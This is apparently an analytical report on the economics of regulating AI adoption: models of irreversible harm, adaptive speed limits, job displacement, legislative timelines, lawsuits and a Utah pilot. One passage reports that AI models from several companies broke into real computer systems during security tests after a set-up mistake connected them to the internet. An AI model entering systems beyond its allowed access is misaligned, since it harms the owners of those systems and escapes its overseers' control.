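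Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many industries, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster happens at a random date, and from then on every industry still using the technology does damage. Some industries can go back to the old technology, but others never can. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that students learn less with them.

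In this model people learn only by waiting. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. If no disaster happens, their estimate falls to 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40, however many industries have adopted the technology.

An industry should switch when this year's gain is bigger than the expected loss:

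N − O > m × [O / (r − g_O) + (D − N) / (r − g_N)]

N and O are the industry's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which the two technologies improve. D is the yearly damage the industry would do after a disaster. The discount rate, r, is how much less people value output for each year they have to wait for it. The chance that a disaster happens this year and leaves the industry stuck is m. The bracket adds up what society would lose in all future years if the industry got stuck. Each year's loss is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

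As years pass without a disaster, m falls and N's advantage over O grows, so every industry eventually switches, starting with the least dangerous.

An earlier version, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), includes a numerical example. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year, half of the industries using the new one would be stuck, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. The formula then gives these results for two versions of the new technology, one of which improves faster than the other:

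| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Industries using it, if it improves 2.6% a year | Industries using it, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Part of the delay would occur even if the new technology were safe, because it starts out no better than the old one. A surprising result is that, after the early years, industries should adopt the new technology more slowly if it improves faster.

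This happens because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The formula has only this year's gain on its left side and the damage in every future year on its right. When the technology improves by 2.6% a year, permanent damage equals 71 years of damage at today's level. At 3.8%, it equals 500 years. Delay also matters less when the technology improves faster, because more of its value lies in the distant future. A one-year delay loses about 1.4% of the total value of the technology's output at the slower rate, but only 0.2% at the faster rate.

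Companies left to themselves would adopt a risky technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Industries might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. A separate tax for each industry could correct both problems. If the government cannot set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a disaster looks unlikely.

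The paradox that a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly depends on damage increasing with the technology's abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that if the damage is a fixed amount, a faster-improving technology should be adopted faster. The same is true in industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. They argue that AI's dangers grow with its abilities. This is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks, but less so for harms that come from mistakes, since a better medical program should make fewer of them.

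The assumption that a stuck industry stays stuck forever is even weaker. If it could escape after fifty years, the formula would predict that 64% of industries use the faster-improving technology by year 20, compared with 18% for the slower one, and the paradox would disappear. Fifty years is still a long time, about as long as American states took to compensate injured workers.

### Trying it to find out

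Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions whether people would learn much by waiting. Laboratories can test a drug or a building material, but some harms depend on how people behave once a technology is widely used. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change how people treat each other when millions use it.

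His model has two periods. In the first, society chooses how widely to adopt the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance that society notices the harm before the second period equals the level of adoption, so it is 50% at half adoption and 100% at full adoption.

Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also damage of 3 if the technology is harmful. There is a 40% chance that it is harmful, and people value second-period payoffs at 90% of first-period ones. Full adoption in the first period is then worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so a society that could learn nothing from adopting the technology should not adopt it.

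If society can reverse its choice, the options are:

- **Full adoption:** it loses 0.2 in the first period but finds out whether the technology is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is safe, in which case society keeps it and gains 1. Otherwise society drops it and gets 0. The total is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34.
- **Half adoption:** it loses 0.1, then adopts fully unless it has noticed a harm. The second period is worth 0.6 × 1 for a safe technology, minus 0.2 × 2 for a harmful one that nobody noticed. The total is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.08.
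- **No adoption:** it learns nothing and faces the same bad bet in the second period, so it stays out and gets 0.

If society cannot reverse its choice, full adoption loses 0.2 in each period, for a total of −0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.38. With half adoption, a society that notices the harm still suffers half of it, which lowers the total to −0.1.

| First-period adoption | Worth, if reversible | Worth, if irreversible |
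|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| Full | 0.34 | −0.38 |

Full adoption is therefore best if society can reverse it, and no adoption is best if it cannot. When adoption is irreversible, a very small trial loses little but reveals too little to justify going further. The best of the larger trials, at 36% adoption, still loses about 0.09.

The answer changes with the chance of harm, and not always in the direction one might expect:

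| Chance of harm | Best first-period adoption with no learning | Best if reversible | Best if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | full | full | 59% |
| 35% | none | full | 46% |
| 40% | none | full | none |

At 30%, irreversibility makes an optimistic society more careful. At 35%, a slightly pessimistic society should still try the technology in nearly half the economy, because it might learn that the technology is safe. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm. (A formula in Gans's 2024 draft would put this limit at about 90%, but that appears to be a sign error, because at 90% full adoption would lose 1.6.)

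The same example can show when testing is better than use. Suppose researchers can test the technology during the first period without anyone adopting it. If adoption is reversible, society should wait for the results only if the tests have more than a 72% chance of revealing a harm. The threshold falls to 25% if adoption is irreversible.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a company can release an AI system immediately or must test it in a limited experiment. After an experiment, the regulator would use the results to decide whether the company can release the system to the public or must withdraw it.

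The weakest part of Gans's case for speed is the assumption that full adoption always reveals a harm in time. If it did so only half the time, even reversible full adoption would lose 0.02. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so early wide use would have revealed very little about the danger.

The model also lets society drop a harmful technology as soon as it notices the harm. If dropping it took the whole second period, the result would be −0.38, the same as for irreversible adoption. A long response delay can therefore make adoption effectively irreversible, even when society is able to withdraw the technology.

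*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the final paper, concludes that slowing AI makes no sense when people can discover its harms only through real use, but that this depends on whether they can undo the deployment. In his commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans wrote that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be difficult to reverse, and called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Such experiments are more cautious than adopting AI everywhere to see what happens.

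### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology at each date. The company learns both by scaling up and by letting time pass, and some side effects appear only after it has done both. The technology is either good or bad, which determines whether more of it is better or worse.

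The company may know more than the regulator. It also has more reason to gamble than society does, because it keeps a large share of the gains or because others suffer much of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a company can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap based on what it has learned so far. For example, it might let a company double its users this year, then allow another doubling if nothing goes wrong and no growth if something does. The company pays nothing as long as it stays under the cap. To find the right cap, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the company but had only its own information.

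A regulator usually can't tell what a company knows or how much it wants to gamble. In their first theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that with this cap, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had run the technology itself, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. They also prove that no other policy can guarantee more.

Suppose, for example, that society gains 1 from further expansion if the technology is good and loses 2 if it is bad, while the company gains 1 or loses only 0.5. Ignoring anything they might learn along the way, society wants to expand if the chance of harm is below one third, and the company wants to expand if it is below two thirds. If the company stops before it reaches the cap, it must think the chance of harm is above two thirds. Society would want it to stop too, so the regulator has no reason to push it further and only needs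 the cap to keep it from expanding too fast.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A regulator could, for example, add a bonus for reaching the cap and still offer the same guarantee. But it would later do better by cancelling the bonus, because a company with private bad news might then stop earlier. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among policies with the best guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it in this way. This matters because companies can ignore a threat if they expect the government to drop it.

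Both theorems assume a strong form of irreversibility, in which the level of the technology can never fall. Going slowly is valuable because a company that has gone too far can't come back. If it could reduce the level without loss, it could expand, look at the results and then shrink again, much as in Gans's reversible case. The assumption also rules out a recall, the most obvious correction, so a regulator in this model that discovers a serious harm can only stop further growth.

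Slower growth can also allow time to make a harmful technology safer through new laws or research. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy when a bad technology can become good, provided this change is no easier at a large scale than at a small one.

The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't give a value for the cap. To calculate one, a regulator would have to know how likely harm is and how much society would gain or lose at each level. It would also need a way to measure the level, and the level of AI is harder to measure than the speed of a car. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

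They also wrote in June 2026 that a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The point about learning is fair, but a good outcome doesn't prove that a decision was right. In Gans's example, irreversible full adoption is a bad bet even though it turns out well 60% of the time.

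### The queue for retraining

The fourth model is about a harm that everyone can see coming. In *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), automation eventually takes over a fixed share of jobs, and the only question is how quickly. It follows the usual S-shaped curve:

workers displaced per year = A × k × a × (1 − a)

Displacement at any time is A × k × a × (1 − a), where A is the share of jobs that automation will eventually take over, a is the fraction of those jobs it has taken over so far, and k is the speed, the same as b in the logistic equation for the spread of a technology. Displacement peaks at A × k / 4 when a is one half, because a × (1 − a) then reaches its maximum of one quarter.

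Displaced workers join a pool of people who are retraining. In Levy Yeyati's main example, they retrain and find other jobs at a rate of 20% a year. The rest may give up and leave the workforce permanently. This is more likely when displaced workers enter the pool quickly relative to the number finishing retraining, and when wages in the remaining jobs fall.

The table compares two speeds when automation eventually takes over 35% of jobs.

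| | Slow (k = 0.15) | Fast (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of final automation | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement, as a share of the workforce | 1.3% a year | 8.75% a year |
| People still in the workforce at the end | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Final wage in the remaining jobs, compared with the start | 80% | 85% |

More than twice as many workers leave the workforce in the fast transition as in the slower one. Wages end up higher after the fast transition because fewer people are left to compete for jobs, so someone who looked only at wages might conclude that the speed had benefited workers.

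Levy Yeyati calculates that the best speed is 0.36, at which adoption takes about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Even at that speed, about 11% of people leave the workforce for good. Companies would go faster because they ignore the crowding they cause for other companies' former workers. How much faster is unknown, since the paper's market speed of 0.90 is only an illustration.

Several of these results follow from the assumptions. The peak is proportional to speed because the shape of the curve and the final amount of automation are fixed. Nobody returns to the workforce because the model doesn't allow it. Faster automation causes more people to leave only because the chance of giving up changes during the transition. If 5% of the pool gave up and 20% retrained every year, one in five displaced workers would eventually give up, however fast automation happened.

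The best speed also depends on how much weight society gives to each harm. In the example, a year out of the workforce counts as five times as bad as a year of unemployment. Levy Yeyati proposes choosing this weight to match the observed gap between the market speed and the best speed. But nobody can observe the best speed, which the model is supposed to find.

The weakest part is the formula for crowding, which divides the number of newly displaced workers by the number finishing retraining. The number finishing is always a fifth of the pool, so training places never run out and a larger pool counts as less crowded. With the example's numbers, and wages at their starting level, the number of people who give up each year is 60% of the newly displaced minus 13% of the pool, or zero if that is negative. Adding people to the pool therefore reduces the number who give up. In a companion paper,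 *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), Levy Yeyati acknowledges that the formula measures how heavily people are using the retraining system, not the length of the queue.

Assuming a fixed number of training places would fit Levy Yeyati's argument better. If a country could retrain 2% of its workforce each year, no queue would form at the slow speed, but at the fast speed more than four newly displaced workers would compete for each place in the peak year. Speed would then matter for the reason he gives, though the size of the effect would probably differ.

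The dial telephone and Chinese imports both left some workers without jobs years later, which supports part of the model. But neither case shows that a shortage of training places was the cause. Skills specific to their old jobs could keep people out of new ones even with no queue for training.

### What waiting costs

Delay means forgoing benefits in all four models, and the loss can be very large. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the faster-improving technology would produce 43% more than the old one after 20 years. By then there is only an 8% chance that it is dangerous, yet 95% of industries should still not be using it. After 40 years it would produce twice as much as the old one and that chance is down to 3%, yet 70% of industries should still be waiting. Giving up this much output to avoid an unlikely disaster makes sense only if the disaster would do damage for centuries.

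In Gans's example, even a test that is always right may not be worth waiting for. If the chance of harm is 10% instead of 40%, irreversible full adoption is worth 1.33, while waiting one period for the test is worth 0.81. The test would prevent a bad outcome one time in ten, but society would lose a period of benefits the other nine times.

Companies may also respond to the threat of regulation by inventing less. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of legal liability. Some of the missing inventions might have been useless or dangerous, so patients didn't necessarily lose an equal share of the benefits. Patients who would have received a better implant couldn't know what they had missed, so they were unlikely to complain to politicians.

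Waiting may even harm the workers it is supposed to protect. In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati adds age to his model and assumes that older workers retrain less successfully and give up more easily. If the workforce is ageing, a country that postpones automation will have older displaced workers when automation arrives. The best speed falls from about 0.35 when 75% of displaced workers are young to about 0.24 when 35% are. Levy Yeyati finds that starting earlier, while workers are younger, can be better, but only under conditions that are hard to meet with realistic numbers for rich countries.

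A year's delay is easier to justify if researchers use it to run tests, or a government uses it to open training centres, than if everyone just waits for something to go wrong. In Levy Yeyati's model, a country should automate faster the more workers it can retrain, so spending money on retraining can be an alternative to slowing down.

### Facts that would settle the argument

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans mainly about whether people can find out about harms without widespread use, and records of past harms could help settle this. Researchers could sample many harms from drugs, chemicals and software, and record whether people discovered each one in testing, through the passage of time or only after mass use. For AI, they could compare the problems companies found before release with those users found afterwards. If testing had caught most of the serious problems, the case for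 waiting would be stronger.

It would also help to measure the time between a decision to abandon a technology and its last significant use, the cost of switching, and how many users never switch. These measurements would show whether a product is closer to Gans's reversible case or to the assumption that its level of use can never fall. The answer will probably differ between uses of AI, because a company can turn off a customer-service chatbot more easily than a hospital can replace a system it has built its records around.

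The paradox about fast-improving technologies depends on whether more capable technologies do more damage. Researchers could check this by comparing the harm per user from successive versions of the same product. If each version did more harm than the last, that would support Acemoglu and Lensman's main assumption. If better versions did less harm, faster improvement would usually be a reason to adopt sooner. Researchers would still need to measure how much the new version adds to output, since people give up that output by waiting.

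Testing Levy Yeyati's model would require comparing places with similar workers and economies that lost the same share of jobs over different lengths of time. If the speed of job loss causes the harm, more people should have left the workforce where the losses came faster, and fewer should have returned. Records of how many people applied for retraining and were turned away would show whether a queue was the reason.

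## How quickly markets, lawmakers and courts are responding to AI

ChatGPT had been available for four years by the end of November 2026. In earlier transitions, four years was often too short for anyone to notice a harm. But economists are already arguing about how many jobs AI has eliminated, several governments have passed laws on it, and some of the first big lawsuits over it have ended.

### White-collar jobs that never appeared

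The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. This estimate, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

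This measures the shortfall but doesn't establish its cause. The researchers mention two possible explanations, the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 and the fact that many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. They also found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed across the economy as a whole. That points more towards AI, but the explanations can't be completely separated because software companies use a lot of AI and also did much of the pandemic hiring.

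### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a count by Goldman Sachs economists reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month in total.

The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, roughly twice the count. But the count may also include layoffs that had little to do with AI, because chief executives may prefer to attribute layoffs to new technology rather than to poor sales.

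The reasons companies give for job cuts can change quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, though businesses were still using AI. A few very large announcements could explain the record in May, or companies may have found other reasons to give. In either case, the monthly figure doesn't reliably show how many people AI is displacing.

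One reason for the low count is that AI often takes over a task without taking over the job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet the country is short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports.

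Companies may be putting off AI layoffs until the next downturn. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that they have historically done this with automation layoffs, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they do so again, many people will lose their jobs just when few employers are hiring. Displaced workers in Sweden and young women in American cities that automated telephone switching did worst in those conditions. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman figures showing that AI layoffs already hurt workers aged 35 and over the most, with job searches about five weeks longer.

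Goldman also estimates that there are 319,000 more construction jobs connected with data centres than the normal trend would predict. But these jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Economists usually call an occupation "exposed" to AI if AI could help with or take over a large share of its tasks. By one common measure, that share is about 7% in construction and 74% in computing and mathematical work.

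*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Most of the difference came from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do their work for them. The paper found no sign of widespread job losses.

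Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, think many people are wrong to blame ChatGPT for the decline in these jobs. They used unemployment-benefit claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. In exposed groups, the risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. Once they accounted for exposed occupations being more sensitive to interest rates, ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. They also found, from millions of LinkedIn profiles, that 2021 graduates were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates.

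Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also tested the interest-rate explanation, and the gap they had found remained, as it did when they excluded technology companies. But the gap shrank when they controlled for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI. The researchers call their results descriptive rather than causal.

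The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because graduates who never get a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefit and so don't appear in the benefit records that Frank and colleagues used. Those records also end in October 2025, and the study's career histories end in December 2024, while the payroll gap kept widening into 2026. The study's evidence is therefore strong for the first two years after ChatGPT's release but weaker for the latest ones.

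Evidence on new graduates is just as mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at all recent graduates and found no significant rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one.

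Both findings could be right. Only some graduates studied the most exposed subjects, and part of the fall in those graduates' earnings came from moving into lower-paying industries. If a programmer takes a lower-paying job in a shop, the unemployment rate doesn't change.

AI seems fairly likely to have reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations. The 19% gap probably overstates AI's effect, because its size depends heavily on the sample and on whether the analysis adjusts for education.

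### What Denmark could measure

Denmark has better records of firms' AI use and wages than most countries. Its statistical office still asked firms about AI in 2022, when the European Union's statistical agency dropped the question, and the government records every wage payment each month. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) combines the survey answers with the wage records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023.

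One study compared each firm's employment with its pre-2023 trend, then compared firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't. Employment at adopters was 6% further below trend after two years and 11% further below by late 2025. The whole effect came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, at firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers. In occupations exposed to AI, employment at adopters was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change.

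Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, because a firm that wants to cut costs might both adopt AI and stop hiring. They also saw little effect on total employment. Industries exposed to AI were shrinking, but AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of that. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank that published the research, said this suggested that people who might have joined AI-using firms had found work elsewhere. If so, the labour market has been correcting the problem fairly well.

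*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes other Danish research, in which Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers whose employers had adopted chatbots with other workers and found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero. This is compatible with the central bank's study, because people who already have jobs may keep them while their employer stops advertising new ones.

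The Danish research also shows how long it can take to detect AI's effects. Firms adopted AI in 2023, the effect took about two years to become clear, and the results were published in September 2026. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the annual company accounts that most such studies use, the margin of error ran from a fall of 8% to a rise of 5%, so they would have found no clear effect. Faster adoption can also make effects harder to measure. By 2025, 43% of Danish firms used AI, and those that didn't were no longer a good comparison group.

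### Call centres

Call centres employ many people in poorer countries and have often given them their first office job. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. That had never happened before in the company's records, which start in 2009.

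The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but a comparison with other office work is better evidence that chatbots caused it. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew at about the same pace as other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. But companies may also have reduced call-centre work by moving customers to websites and apps that don't use AI.

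The Philippines is an important exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure includes software and back-office work as well as call centres, so overall growth could hide a decline in the jobs most exposed to chatbots.

Revelio Labs also found that when call-centre workers in middle-income countries change jobs, only 10.8% move to better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Another half stay in customer service or move to sales or office work, usually for lower pay. Like the weavers who took up silk, many are moving into the work most like their old job, and AI may affect that work next.

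Workers can notice changes in the job market faster than they can act on them. A student who saw the first payroll figures in August 2025 and started a different four-year degree that autumn will graduate in 2029. The slowest step for governments deciding whether to help workers has so far been detecting AI's effect on jobs, because economists still disagree about how many workers it has affected.

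### The EU's long timetable

The European Union started work on AI legislation unusually early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so lawmakers added some during negotiations.

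| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on a few uses apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Most high-risk rules, original date | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Most high-risk rules, postponed date | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
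| Rules for AI inside regulated products, postponed from August 2027 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The Commission proposed the postponements in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Deciding on the act took 39 months. With the postponements, acting on it will take about as long, since the rules for most high-risk systems will apply 40 months after the act entered into force. Noticing the harms was hardly a problem, because legislators had anticipated many of them.

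### China, the United States and Britain

China moved much faster. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The regulator didn't need a vote in an elected parliament. Speed also served the government's interests, since the rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" as well as protect users. China has been slower with a general AI law. In November 2026, its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

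The US Congress has not passed a general AI law, and the biggest step so far came from California. A state senator introduced a safety bill for the most powerful models in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A milder law passed a year later and took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill was introduced. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month, he had said he didn't mind some guardrails.

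Britain's government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it had no bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter.

International agreement is slower still. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person's decision. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules, The Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Deciding is the slow step here because the talks need the consent of countries that are building the weapons.

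### How many models come out while a law is pending?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 count as the major models in between, OpenAI released a new one slightly more often than every six months. At that pace, a company would release one or two models during China's nine months, four during California's 23, and thirteen or fourteen between the EU's proposal and the postponed start of its high-risk rules.

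The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has also had trouble keeping up with AI. The first edition came out in January 2025. By October the team had decided that a yearly report was too slow, and it published two shorter updates before the second edition appeared in February 2026. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose bad rules if they act on early evidence but leave people unprotected if they wait for more.

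Models can also improve a lot between releases. Frank and colleagues cite research that found the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace continued through the EU's sixteen-month postponement, the length would grow about fortyfold.

Counting releases exaggerates the problem in some ways, because a new model may do nothing that an old law doesn't already cover. A ban on using AI to screen job applicants unfairly can cover new models without naming them. Laws go out of date faster when they depend on a technical detail. The EU act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with fewer.

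### Three lawsuits

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began downloading pirated books in 2021. Three writers sued in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that using books to train an AI model was fair use, which copyright law allows, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

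The court took ten months to rule, and the parties settled three months later. Writers took more than three years to notice, because they couldn't see what companies had used for training. Many first found out in September 2023, when *The Atlantic* published a searchable database of one pirated collection that several companies had used. Because the case settled, no appeal court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training, which matters to far more people than the payment does.

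Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October. She argued that the product's design was defective, much as the parents in the Snapchat case had. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

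Twenty-one months after Sewell's death, in November 2025, Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18. Public criticism and new laws probably contributed to the change, as well as the lawsuit. Deciding was the slowest step. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial, so courts elsewhere got only a preliminary ruling from one trial judge.

Both cases were about harm that had already happened. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to prevent future harm. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

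A judge can issue a temporary order within weeks, so the courts could in theory provide the fastest correction. But judges usually want evidence that serious harm is close before they stop a business from operating, and the warnings are about harm that hasn't happened. The companies would almost certainly appeal any order, and the case could then take as long as *MacPherson* or longer.

### An investigation within a month

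Responses can be much faster when nobody has to pass a law or win a case. An incident in July 2026 involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated it the next month.

Other companies reported problems in the same period. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

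Noticing and investigating took only weeks, partly because the companies ran the tests themselves and had records of what their models did. An economist studying hiring, by contrast, has to wait for thousands of employers to fill in a survey. A company can also decide quickly, since it can correct a faulty test without anyone else's permission.

Industry-wide action is the slowest step. METR can recommend a change, but it has no legal power to demand a company's records or make other developers follow its advice.

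## Ways to keep AI deployment correctable

Suppose again that a technology climbs from 10% to 90% adoption in eight years, that people notice a harm at 5%, and that a correction takes effect ten years later, at 93%. If the technology spread half as fast, or the response took five years instead of ten, the correction would take effect at 45% adoption. Noticing the harm at 1% instead of 5% would help less, lowering the figure from 93% to 71%. Making the technology easier to withdraw would not change these figures, but it would make a correction at 93% less disruptive.

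Slowing the spread of AI also delays its benefits, but responding to problems faster does not. It therefore makes sense to speed up the response where possible, and to slow deployment only for uses where it isn't.

### Acne treatment in three stages

Utah lets some AI companies expand in steps. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a rule for one product for a limited time, but only jointly with the agency that regulates the industry.

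Since October 2026 the company Nolla Health has used this arrangement to prescribe acne creams to adults who have not seen a doctor. Its app analyses photographs of the patient's face and a medical history, then chooses from a list of preapproved treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027 (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

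Five hundred patients can reveal only fairly common problems. If the treatment seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 500 is 39% (1 − 0.999^500). Even if none of the 500 is seriously harmed, Utah can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious harm is below about 6 in 1,000, which is probably good enough for acne cream but not for a drug that could kill.

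Utah has a stricter test for Legion, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. An AI with a long-run agreement rate of 97% has about one chance in eight of meeting the first threshold by luck, but almost no chance of meeting the second.

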